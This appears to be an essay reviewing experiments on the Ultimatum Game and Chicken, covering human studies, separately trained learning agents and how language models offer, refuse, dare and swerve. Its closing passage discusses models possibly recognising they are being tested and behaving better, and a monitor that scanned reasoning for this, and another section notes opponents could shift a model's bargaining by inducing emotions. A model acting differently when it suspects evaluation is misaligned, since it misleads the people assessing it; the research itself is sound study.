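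Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers when refusal cost the proposer money, but only 6.5% in the impunity game, where it didn't. Yet they reported feeling angrier in the impunity game. Facial sensors recorded more frowning at unfair offers among some players, but frowning didn't predict refusal. If anger drove refusals directly, responders should have refused more often in the impunity game.

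The experiments differ on how many people refuse an offer when refusing doesn't affect the proposer. In Yamagishi's impunity games, refusals were about half as common as in the ordinary game, while in those of Buskens and colleagues they were a fifth as common. Repetition may account for some of the gap, since people are probably less willing to give up money for no effect by the twentieth time. Both groups found many more refusals when the proposer stood to lose, so most people who refuse an unfair offer do consider what refusing will achieve, though a minority would refuse regardless.

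The 33.3% rejection rate is below the 37.5% threshold for the 5-or-2 game, so in an ordinary Ultimatum Game a proposer facing these responders would average $5.33 by offering $2, and only $5 by offering half. With the responders in the 2003 experiment, offering half would have earned more on average. A proposer who has seen one group could therefore easily be wrong about the other.

### Second thoughts and larger sums

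If refusals are impulsive mistakes, people should refuse less often when they think harder. Calvillo and Burgeno tested this using a measure of *cognitive reflection*, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind. Students who did better on the puzzles accepted more offers, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in how many offers students accepted. De Neys and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

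Experiments that interfere with people's thinking give mixed results. Calvillo and Burgeno review several in which responders refused more often under time pressure, after too little sleep or when drunk, and one in which a ten-minute wait made them accept more often. But in a 2006 experiment, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a part of the brain involved in self-control, and people accepted more unfair offers. They seemed to need self-control to resist the impulse to take the money. Careful thought probably lowers refusals somewhat, but many careful thinkers still refuse.

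A more serious challenge is that people may refuse less often when the sums are larger. A responder who refuses $2 gives up only the price of a coffee, and defenders of the classical view expect refusals to fade as they become more expensive. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts no change, because multiplying the stake by a thousand multiplies both the responder's money and the gap between the two players' payoffs by a thousand. The minimum share the responder will accept therefore stays at a/(1 + 2a).

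Early experiments seemed to favour that prediction. Falk cites one with $100 to divide, in which some responders refused as much as $30, and another in Indonesia, where refusals didn't depend on the stake even when it rose to about 15% of the country's annual income per person. But proposers with a lot to lose made few low offers, so responders had hardly any to refuse.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues got around this in 2011. They worded their instructions to encourage low offers and ran the game in villages in Northeast India, where they could afford stakes that were very large by local standards. The 916 participants played for one of four sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). As the stake grew, proposers offered a smaller share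 and responders refused low offers less often. Andersen and colleagues reported that refusals approached zero at the highest stake, where turning down a 20% offer meant giving up 320 hours' pay, or eight weeks of full-time work.

Polachek and colleagues relay other researchers' warning that the sample was modest for a finding of this kind, though the result fits common sense. The refusal rate needed to deter a 20% offer is 37.5% whether the stake is $10 or $10 million, at least for a proposer who cares only about average earnings. If people refuse less as the stake rises, responders' threat to refuse weakens just when a fair share is worth the most. An agent that kept to the fair policy at any stake would apparently be behaving differently from people.

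The Indian experiment enlarged the prize, but the worst outcome was still getting nothing. Failure in a war would be worse than that, so Chicken is the better comparison for war.

### Daring and crashing

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published an early set of Chicken experiments in 1966. They varied how much both players lost if neither swerved and held the other payoffs fixed. People swerved more often when that loss was larger, as they would in the mixed equilibrium.

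The same pairs played many rounds, however, so a player could swerve to encourage cooperation or dare to look tough. The results therefore don't show how two strangers would play a single game. Daring less often also doesn't always reduce losses. If each driver dares independently with probability q, they crash in q² of games, and each loses an average of q²K per game in crashes. When K rises from 10 to 40, that loss shrinks only if people dare less than half as often as before. In the mixed equilibrium, they would dare a quarter as often. If they dared only slightly less often than before, they would crash less often but lose more on average.

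Outcomes also depend on whether players can tell each other apart. In 2011 Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman ran a Hawk–Dove game in which people could adjust their moves continuously. When everyone belonged to one group and played against the group's average, the amount of daring moved toward the mixed equilibrium, in which crashes are regular. When there were two groups and each played against the other, one group mostly dared and the other mostly yielded. The yielding group avoided most crashes but got the worse deal every time. The groups didn't differ in strength or merit, so an arbitrary label was enough to decide which one dared. Recommendations from an experimenter can have the same effect.

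Whether a dislike of inequality would make people crash rather than swerve in Chicken depends on how bad the crash is. Treat the payoffs as dollars and suppose the other driver is certain to dare. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, swerving is worth −1 − 2a, because the other driver ends up $2 ahead. Crashing leaves the two equal and is worth −K. If K is 2, anyone with a above 0.5 would rather crash than swerve, which is 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's mix. If K is 10, only someone with a above 4.5 would rather crash, and nobody in their mix has an a that high. People who refuse a $3 offer because they dislike inequality should therefore still swerve when the crash is bad enough.

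The same people may not want to dare even against a driver who is certain to swerve. Daring is then worth 1 − 2b, which is negative if b is above 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt assign b = 0.6 to 40% of people. Two drivers with a = 1 and b = 0.6 would be playing a different game from the one in the payoff table. At K = 2, each wants to swerve if the other swerves and dare if the other dares, as in the Stag Hunt, so each has to trust the other to swerve. At K = 10, each prefers to swerve whatever the other does, so both swerve without needing that trust.

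Tibor Neugebauer, Anders Poulsen and Arthur Schram ran a Hawk–Dove experiment in 2008 to test models of fairness, and found mostly selfish, rational play that the leading models didn't predict. A selfish player yields to someone who is sure to dare, unlike an Ultimatum Game responder who refuses $3 to spite a greedy proposer. One plausible reason is that refusing $3 hurts the proposer more than twice as much as the responder, while a crash hurts both drivers equally.

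## Whether agents trained apart will share a standard of fairness

The fair policy refuses unfair offers to get fair ones, which wastes little only when two agents have similar ideas of fairness. In the $10 game, two honest agents lose about 38 cents on average if their standards differ by 20 cents, but $3.75 if they differ by $3. Yudkowsky thinks agents could converge on one standard, but pessimists doubt that they will if they learned to bargain separately.

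Torges explains that an agent usually earns less reward when it fails to reach deals during training, so it learns to get along with its training partners. If two companies train their systems separately, neither system has had to get along with the other. The systems may also start with different beliefs, so that one considers its own threat credible and the other takes it for a bluff. Torges suggests that such differences could come from accidents of training, such as the random starting values of a neural network.

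### Games in which reasonable standards clash

Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game *symmetric* if, for any pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the same pair with the payoffs swapped. Chicken is symmetric because either driver can get 1 while the other gets −1. The concert game, in which two people get 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, is also symmetric. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin they can both see, each averages 2.5. No other arrangement has a higher total, and the averages are equal, so the coin toss is acceptable both to someone who cares about the total and to someone who cares about equality. An equal split in the $10 game also satisfies all the usual standards.

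The agreement breaks down when one concert has the larger total and the other is more equal. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Column goes to Bach | Column goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Different standards now favour different outcomes.

| Outcome | Row | Column | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
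|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the most to whoever gets less. The coin toss maximises the product of the gains, so it is the Nash solution. It also gives each player three-quarters of the most they could get, which makes it the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

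If Row's developer trained it to maximise the total and Column's developer trained it to prefer the equal outcome, Row goes to Bach, Column goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. If the standards are swapped, Row goes to Stravinsky for the equal outcome, although that outcome gives it 2 less, and Column goes to Bach for the larger total, although that outcome gives it 1 less. Two agents can therefore clash even when each is aiming for the outcome that is better for the other.

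When the players disagree about which concert is fair, the fair policy makes about half the deals fail, compared with only about 4% for a 20-cent disagreement over $10. One player proposes a concert and the other accepts or refuses. If Row proposes Bach and Column thinks Stravinsky is fair, Column has to keep Row's average below 2, so it accepts just under half the time. If Column proposes Stravinsky and Row thinks Bach is fair, Row also accepts just under half the time, because Column would get 2 from Stravinsky instead of 1 from Bach.

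Standards of fairness still rule out some outcomes. If one concert gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player would prefer the second concert, but Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial standard would recommend it. An agent that insisted on it would just be greedy. The difficult cases are those where each side can defend its demand with a principle it would still apply if the positions were reversed.

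### Experiments with learning agents

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into this problem. Two of their four games have a single cooperative outcome that both players can agree on. One is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

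The other two games are bargaining problems. One is the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly, and the other is a version of the Coin Game. In this version, the players must step on some coins together to collect them, but either player can collect the others alone. The players get the highest total by collecting only the shared coins, but one player benefits more. A player who cares about equality would therefore occasionally let the worse-off player take a coin alone.

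The researchers trained agents in two ways. In the first, called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent adjusts its play by considering how the change will affect what its partner learns. The researchers give it no standard of fairness. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, they choose a standard, and the agent learns to cooperate according to it and to punish a partner that departs from it. The two standards they used were the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

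They then had agents play both with their training partners and with agents from separate training runs. In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than training partners if they had the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they had different ones.

Nobody told the LOLA agents what was fair. In the concert game, some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but often failed to coordinate with agents from other pairs. Two developers who ran the same algorithm could therefore produce incompatible agents without disagreeing about fairness.

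For the bargaining Coin Game, the researchers reported the tit-for-tat agents' scores for each combination of standards. A score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two standards, and 0 is complete failure.

| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
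| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards did severe harm when the first player cared only about the total and the second wanted equality (0.12), but almost none when the standards were swapped (0.92). The likely reason is that the first player gains more from the shared coins, so a second player who wants equality takes some coins alone, and the first player treats this as cheating. With the standards swapped, neither player takes anything the other objects to. In the experiments, agents did punish partners who were only following another impartial standard.

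The agents marked "either" could switch standards. Each started with one and, if its partner seemed to be following another, picked again at random from those it accepted. It punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. In the worst pairing, making the first player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second player flexible raised it to 0.69. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no standard in common.

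A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up on the stubborn one's terms, and Stastny and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided entirely. Suppose that Row plays its part of an equilibrium that favours Bach, and Column plays its part of one that favours Stravinsky. Row can't average more than the 2 it would get in the Stravinsky equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from that equilibrium. For the same reason, Column can't average more than the 1 it would get in the Bach equilibrium. They could reach these averages by spending a third of the rounds together at each concert and a third apart. Armstrong's proposal, in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share, has the same outcome. An agent that does better than this against a range of standards gives others a reason to exploit it.

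These experiments show that a clash of standards can ruin cooperation, but they don't show how often developers would choose clashing standards. The researchers picked the standards themselves, and in the concert game they discarded agents that were supposed to maximise the total but had learned the equal outcome instead. The agents knew each other's payoffs, which real bargainers often don't, but had no way to discuss the problem.

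### Later experiments

Later machine learning research suggests that some failures between separately trained agents have nothing to do with fairness. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds can fail to cooperate even in fully cooperative games. They have learned different habits, such as which side to pass on, although either habit would suit both equally well if they shared it. This may explain the small losses in the 2021 experiments between agents with the same standard.

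Language models can also talk to each other before they decide. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) found that Claude 2 was very good at reaching agreement with a copy of itself but fell in the rankings when it faced other models. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), researchers told models to be fair, greedy or selfless in an Ultimatum Game. Only pairs of fair agents reached a deal every time, though pairs of greedy agents did so in 93.7% of games. But fairness in that game meant an equal split, so two fair agents had nothing to disagree about.

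*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studies a problem in which standards of fairness conflict. Two language models had to divide scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care places, among eight patients. One model received documents on an ethical theory, such as one that gives priority to the total benefit or to the worst-off patient. The other had no such guidance or was told to favour certain demographic groups. After three rounds of argument, their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither model's own proposal met. The models with an assigned theory didn't follow it consistently, and leaned toward some theories whatever their instructions. Two models given different standards may therefore be more alike than their developers intended. But the patients' treatment didn't depend on the models reaching a deal, so the experiment provides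 little evidence about whether they would have held out if failing to agree had made the outcome worse for patients.

### What people from different societies do

People also learn to bargain in separate groups. Torges cites experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in fifteen small-scale societies and published in 2005. Average offers in the Ultimatum Game ranged from 25% to 57%, while those of Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%. If these averages reflected what each group considered fair, a proposer from the least generous society would offer $2.50 out of $10. A responder who thought $5 was fair and followed the fair policy would refuse a third of the time. But an average offer also depends on what proposers expect others to refuse, so it is only a rough guide to what a society considers fair.

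Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen pooled ultimatum game results from many countries in 2004. The average offer across 37 studies was 40% (Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). Torges reports that Oosterbeek and his colleagues found systematic cultural differences among responders but not among proposers. Proposers who make similar offers everywhere will therefore be refused more often in some places than in others, even when proposer and responder come from the same society.

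Studies in which people from different cultures play each other are a closer comparison. Torges quotes a 2011 review by David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang, which found that in most such studies people cooperated less and competed more than people playing within their own culture. Torges considers this weak evidence, since people may distrust strangers whatever their standards of fairness.

In the Netherlands, Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*, tested whether people can learn what an unfamiliar group will accept. They first asked 210 responders which offers they would accept from a proposer with 20 units of money. Responders who started with nothing usually wanted about half, while those who already had 10 or 20 units accepted much less. The researchers then marked each of three of these groups with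 a neutral symbol.

Another 420 people then made repeated offers to responders from each group, seeing only the symbol and whether the responder accepted. Their offers moved toward what each group would accept. In some rounds the responders were computers that accepted and refused exactly as the people did, and proposers offered them about 0.3 units less on average. Afterward, proposers overestimated how much the most lenient human group demanded. They had disliked making low offers to people, so they rarely found out that such offers would succeed. The mistake cost them a little money, but it made refusals less likely.

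This is encouraging for agents that meet often and lose little when a deal fails. However, the responders never changed what they would accept. If they had known that proposers were adapting to them, they would have had a reason to demand more, just as a stubborn agent profits from a flexible one. An agent with a single chance to avoid a war couldn't learn by trial and error. The proposers also learned only which offers each group would accept, and the three groups may have had the same standard of fairness. A responder who already has 20 units and accepts a small offer may care about equality just as much as one who starts with nothing and insists on half.

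### Reasons to expect convergence

The simplest argument for convergence is DiGiovanni's point that more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. If two agents each demand a share of $10 and get it only when their demands total no more than $10, $5 is the most an agent can demand and still reach a deal with a copy of itself. People also seem to treat an exactly equal split as special. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites a large study by Lin and colleagues in which responders accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

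An equal demand isn't always the best reply, though. Suppose two-thirds of agents demand $4 and one-third demand $6. Those demanding $4 always get it, and those demanding $6 get it two-thirds of the time, so both groups average $4. One meeting in nine ends without a deal because both agents demand $6. An agent that switched to demanding $5 would also succeed two-thirds of the time and average only $3.33, even though everyone would get $5 if they all demanded it.

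The argument is weaker still in the asymmetric concert game, where either standard works perfectly among agents that share it. If chance decides who plays Row, agents that favour the total average 2.5 with each other, and agents that favour equality average 2. When the two kinds meet, both get nothing. Favouring the total therefore has the higher average payoff if more than about 44% of agents do so, and favouring equality has the higher payoff if fewer do. Training rewards an agent for matching its training partners, so two populations trained separately could settle on different standards and have no reason to change until they met.

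Torges describes how developers might end up with compatible systems without planning to. Two companies could notice that early versions of their systems bargain badly together and adjust each until they bargain well. Or one firm could sell a bargaining component so good that every developer uses it. Torges considers neither outcome guaranteed, and the first works only if the early failures are survivable and later systems behave like the early ones.

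Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers first train language models on much of the same human writing, so the models may absorb similar ideas of fairness. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models played a game in which two players must divide discs on a board without talking, and both lose if they claim the same disc. The models were paired with the recorded choices of 93 students. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. Nothing in the payoffs made that rule correct, so the model probably learned the convention from human writing.

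Shared training text doesn't ensure coordination, however. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that when models couldn't communicate, they chose the same option in only 47% of scenarios like the concert game, no better than chance. Each company also trains its models further in its own way after this first stage. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that models' fairness in bargaining comes from the first stage and that further training to maximise reward can eliminate equal splits. Differences in later training may explain why models from some companies offered less than others in Affonso's experiments. Competition might lead companies to train their models to bargain harder, since customers want agents that get them good deals.

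Even a standard that all models share can be wasteful. In negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both models asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. Almost half of these equal splits had a poor result, often because the models hadn't found out that one of them needed the resource more.

AI systems could also spread a standard by enforcing it. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models this with 100 simulated people who only propose and 100 who only respond. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%. Responders either accept both offers or insist on 50%, and people tend to copy whoever earns more. The model then adds AI agents that never change their behaviour.

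AI responders that insisted on half were much more effective at making people fair than AI proposers that always offered half. A strict responder makes low offers less profitable, while a generous proposer gives strict and lenient responders the same amount, so responders gain nothing by being strict. When people copied better earners only slightly more often than others, one strict AI responder was enough to make everyone fair. When people almost always copied the better earner, it took about 58, and no number of generous proposers worked. About eight proposers were enough if they offered half to strict responders and 10% to lenient ones, because responders then earned more by being strict. But these proposers had to know each responder's minimum in advance, and they produced fairness in only about half of the settings tested, compared with about 88% for combinations of the simpler agents.

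Every fair agent in this model has the same standard, an equal split. Suppose instead that half the responders in the $10 game insist on at least $5, a tenth insist on at least $6, and the rest accept anything. A proposer averages $4.50 by offering $5, $4 by offering $6, and $3.60 by offering $1. It therefore offers $5, and the responders that insist on $6 reject it.

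## How language models play both games

Song and colleagues fixed their AI agents' behaviour in advance. Companies don't write out a language model's bargaining rules this way, so researchers have to have a model play the games and see what it does, as several groups did in 2026. Most of their results concern what models offer, but bargaining fails only when a player refuses an offer in the Ultimatum Game or the players crash in Chicken.

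### What models offer

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the Ultimatum Game to six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In one version, the model had $10 to divide with another AI model and was told that neither would get anything if the other declined. It had to state its proposal and explain it. In other versions, the responder was a person, or a person with $10 to divide asked the model for advice. They used sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and repeated each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time.

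Araujo and Uhlig describe three styles of play. In "Spock mode", a model reasons backward from the responder's choice and offers very little. GPT-5 mini came closest to this, offering 7.5% on average, or 75 cents out of $10. In "Human mode", a model offers something near an equal split and talks about fairness. In "Altruistic mode", it gives away more than half. Llama 3.2 3B offered 68% on average and Mistral 7B offered 62%.

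Offering more than half makes little sense for a proposer who wants money, since nearly every responder would accept half. The models' explanations suggest that they were trying to avoid a refusal, even if that left the proposer with very little. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give $9 to the other side's AI, to be sure of getting something. Some explanations were wrong about the game, calling it zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat when there was only one round. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training the models to be helpful and polite made them too generous, but they didn't test the same models before that training. They also caution that a model's explanation may not reveal how it arrived at its offer.

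The same model could play differently under different conditions. Araujo and Uhlig estimated that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when advising a person. Larger sums lowered the offers of four models, raised Gemma's and made no difference to GPT-5 mini's.

Polachek and colleagues tested whether proposers take the risk of refusal into account. They gave ten models the instructions from the high-stakes experiment in India, with between 20 and 200,000 rupees to divide, and then a Dictator Game in which the other player couldn't refuse. They ran each condition 150 times with each model.

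Five models offered more when the other side could refuse (the Ultimatum Game) than when it couldn't (the Dictator Game): GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five did the opposite: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the two games. The models may instead have taken the Dictator Game as an invitation to be charitable. Either way, fear of refusal doesn't explain their offers, so a responder would probably gain little by threatening to refuse.

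DeepSeek-R1 behaved much more like the proposer in the classical theory. It nearly always gave nothing in the Dictator Game, and its most common offer in the Ultimatum Game was one rupee, although it often offered more. Its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being refused. One rupee is 5% of the smallest stake and a negligible share of the others, and people usually refuse such offers unless the stakes are very large. A proposer can therefore take the risk of refusal into account and still underestimate it.

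Affonso found differences between companies. Anthropic's Claude models offered between 40% and 50%, close to what people offer, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

### What models would refuse

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder. The table gives the averages over all stakes and pairings.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
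| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Each model's average offer is above its own average minimum, so on these figures two copies of the same model would always reach a deal, but different models would often fail to. If each proposer makes its average offer and each responder applies its average minimum, 10 of the 30 pairings of different models end in refusal. GPT-5 mini's offer is too low for all five of the others. Mistral would refuse every offer except those from itself and the small Llama. This is a rough calculation, because the averages combine small sums with large ones, and cases where the model advised people with cases where it played on its own behalf.

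The averages also don't show that DeepSeek would refuse the offer it recommends. When it advised a person making an offer to an AI, it recommended about 10%. When a person made the offer to DeepSeek, the minimum it would accept was about 27% with $10 at stake, and still above 10% at larger stakes. Araujo and Uhlig estimated proposers' losses by assuming that a model's best guess about another AI's minimum is its own minimum. On that assumption, a person who followed DeepSeek's advice would be refused and lose the whole payoff every time.

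GPT-5 mini did almost as badly in the same situation, losing 96% of what the person could have earned, even though its offers and its minimum both averaged only about 1% of the money. This may be partly because Araujo and Uhlig applied the average minimum to every copy, and a few high answers can raise that average above what most copies would accept. But a proposer looking for the smallest acceptable offer does risk going slightly too low and getting nothing.

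Most of these minimums would do little to secure a fair split. On average across all stakes, four of the six models would accept a fifth of the money, so a proposer who knew this could keep four-fifths. The Californian students usually refused such offers. Among the models, Mistral is the clearest exception, since its minimum was close to half at every stake.

DeepSeek and Gemma demanded a little more when the stake was small, with minimums of about 24% and 20% of $10. But each tenfold increase in the stake lowered DeepSeek's minimum by 6.6 percentage points, Gemma's by 5.8 and the small Llama's by 4.9. GPT-5 mini's and Mistral's hardly changed, and the large Llama's rose by 2.7. So for half the models, the threat to refuse weakened as the stakes grew, as it did among people in India.

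Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the lowest share it would accept before anyone had made an offer, when a tough answer had no consequences. They didn't then offer each model less than its minimum, so a model that said it wanted half might still have taken $2. Their results describe the models' policies, but the classical view and its critics disagree about whether a responder would keep to its policy.

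Affonso's experiments with other games offer a hint about this. Models played several games of cooperation, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds, with the last round known in advance. A player who defects in the last round cannot be punished for it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini seems to follow a policy only while it benefits from it, and might therefore take the dollar in a single Ultimatum Game. Claude seems more likely to keep to a policy after the benefit ends. Affonso adds that models that still cooperate at the end may value cooperation for its own sake or may not reason backward from the last round.

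Affonso also tested a game in which two players each ask for a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. When 16 models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played bargaining games against one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two average demands therefore total at most 102%, and usually less than 100%, so these models were more likely to leave tokens unclaimed than to demand too much between them. Individual demands can be higher than the average, but these results show little sign of the incompatible demands that pessimists fear.

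Instructions can make models less willing to settle. In the 2025 experiment, pairs told to be greedy sometimes failed to reach a deal, while pairs told to be fair always reached one. Araujo and Uhlig avoided such instructions to see what models do by default. They cite work by Ayato Kitadai and colleagues in which assigning models an age, gender and personality made them play more like people. A company that tells its purchasing agent to bargain hard may therefore get more refusals than models gave by default.

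### Daring and swerving

*GT-HarmBench* includes 379 Chicken scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a published catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario that appears to be a game of Chicken, someone has altered a ledger shared by two payment companies. Each company's security chief can report the breach or keep quiet. If only one chief reports it, that chief's company takes the blame and loses clients to the other. If neither does, the false records may spread and both companies could face catastrophic penalties.

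One copy of a model read the story from one side and recommended a move. A second copy did the same for the other side, without knowing what the first had chosen. Across 15 models, both copies swerved in 77% of the Chicken scenarios. In another 13%, one dared and the other swerved, and the remaining 10% were crashes or unusable answers. Both copies cooperated in only 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Results differed widely between models, as these seven examples show.

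| Model | Both swerve | One dares | Crash or unusable answer | Both cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% | 27% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma but swerved in Chicken. The payoffs explain their caution in Chicken better than a general habit of cooperating would, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides only in Chicken.

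Nine of the 15 models reached the compromise in at least 90% of the scenarios. But a driver who expects the other to swerve can gain by daring. Claude Opus 4.5 dared so rarely that, with the payoffs used here for Chicken, daring against it would yield more than 0.7 on average and swerving about zero. Daring against Grok 4.1 Fast would usually be a mistake. Models that nearly always swerve avoid crashes with each other, but another agent that recognised them could exploit them by daring every time.

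The researchers unintentionally demonstrated the danger of such a belief. In another experiment with six models, they added a message to each story saying that the other side intended to cooperate, which in Chicken means swerving. Crashes rose from 6% to 26%. When the story instead said that a binding contract committed the other side to swerve, crashes rose to 38%. With a crash payoff of −10, the increase from 6% to 38% would raise each driver's average loss from crashes from 0.6 to 3.8.

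The models responded reasonably to what they had read. But both copies received the same assurance, and it proved false when both acted on it. This resembles the pessimists' example of two drivers who each underestimate the chance that the other will dare, except that here the researchers gave the models the mistaken belief. A contract that really bound one driver to swerve would have prevented the crash, so the experiment shows the effect of false reassurance better than it shows the effect of contracts.

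Affonso's 25 models also tended to be cautious. They played ordinary Chicken and a version with a worse crash. Across both, 20 of the models took the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds. Affonso combines the two versions into one measure, so we can't tell whether models dared less when the crash was worse, as they would in the mixed equilibrium. Players also met repeatedly, which gave them reasons to dare or swerve that they wouldn't have in a single game.

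Smaller models vary more. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play single rounds of Chicken against one another, 300 times per matchup. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never dared. A buyer who switched from the 30B version to the 8B to save money would get nearly the opposite strategy.

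On a scale from 0 to 100, the two Granite models that never dared had the best scores of the ten, 87.5 and 87.3, while the one that nearly always dared had the worst, 69.6. Enough of the other models in this group must have dared to make swerving the better choice. In a group made up mostly of models like Claude Opus 4.5, the ranking would probably have been reversed. How well a model bargains therefore depends on which models it meets, as pessimists argue about more capable agents.

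The same model can play Chicken very differently in different tests. In *GT-HarmBench*, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B both swerved in 90% of the scenarios. In the experiment by Mammadli and colleagues, the model scored 69.9, almost the same as Granite 4.1 8B, which suggests that it dared in most rounds. The two tests used different payoffs and wording, and one of them put the choice in a realistic story.

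### Fear, anger and unknown odds

Anger may help people carry out a threat to refuse an offer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced something like an emotion in language models to see how their choices changed. They either told a model in the prompt to feel a certain emotion or altered its internal activity while it was working, then had it choose between a sure sum and a gamble. These choices are more relevant to Chicken than to refusal in the Ultimatum Game, because a driver who dares is gambling on the other driver's move.

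Given a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on and no emotion was induced. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was clearly better. Anger made it gamble even when the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure sum. Inducing emotions by altering the model's internal activity had weaker effects, more like those of emotions on people. For example, fear induced this way made the model more cautious, but its choices still depended on how much it could win.

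In Chicken, an angry model might dare when the risk of a crash is too high, and a frightened one might swerve when daring would pay off. Anyone who can influence a model's apparent mood, including its opponent in a negotiation, may therefore be able to change how it bargains. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more rational but also more susceptible to induced emotions, so better reasoning may not protect them.

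They also found that Qwen3 strongly preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when nothing in the prompt suggested that the unknown odds were worse. Drivers in Chicken rarely know how likely the other is to dare. If other models share this preference, it may be one reason so many of them swerve. In that case, they might dare more often as they get better at predicting one another, or once someone assures them that the other side will yield.

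### How much the set-up changes the answers

Both games appear in many textbooks, and some models recognise them easily. *GT-HarmBench* tested whether models could identify which game a story represented. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were right about 97% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B was right 11% of the time. A model that recognises Chicken may repeat what it has read about the game instead of working out what to do, and it may be less cautious in a real dispute that is harder to recognise as Chicken.

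A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. The researchers used another model to look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models, and it flagged only 9 of 2,666 samples, including one from a Chicken scenario. That is reassuring, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and for some models the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning.

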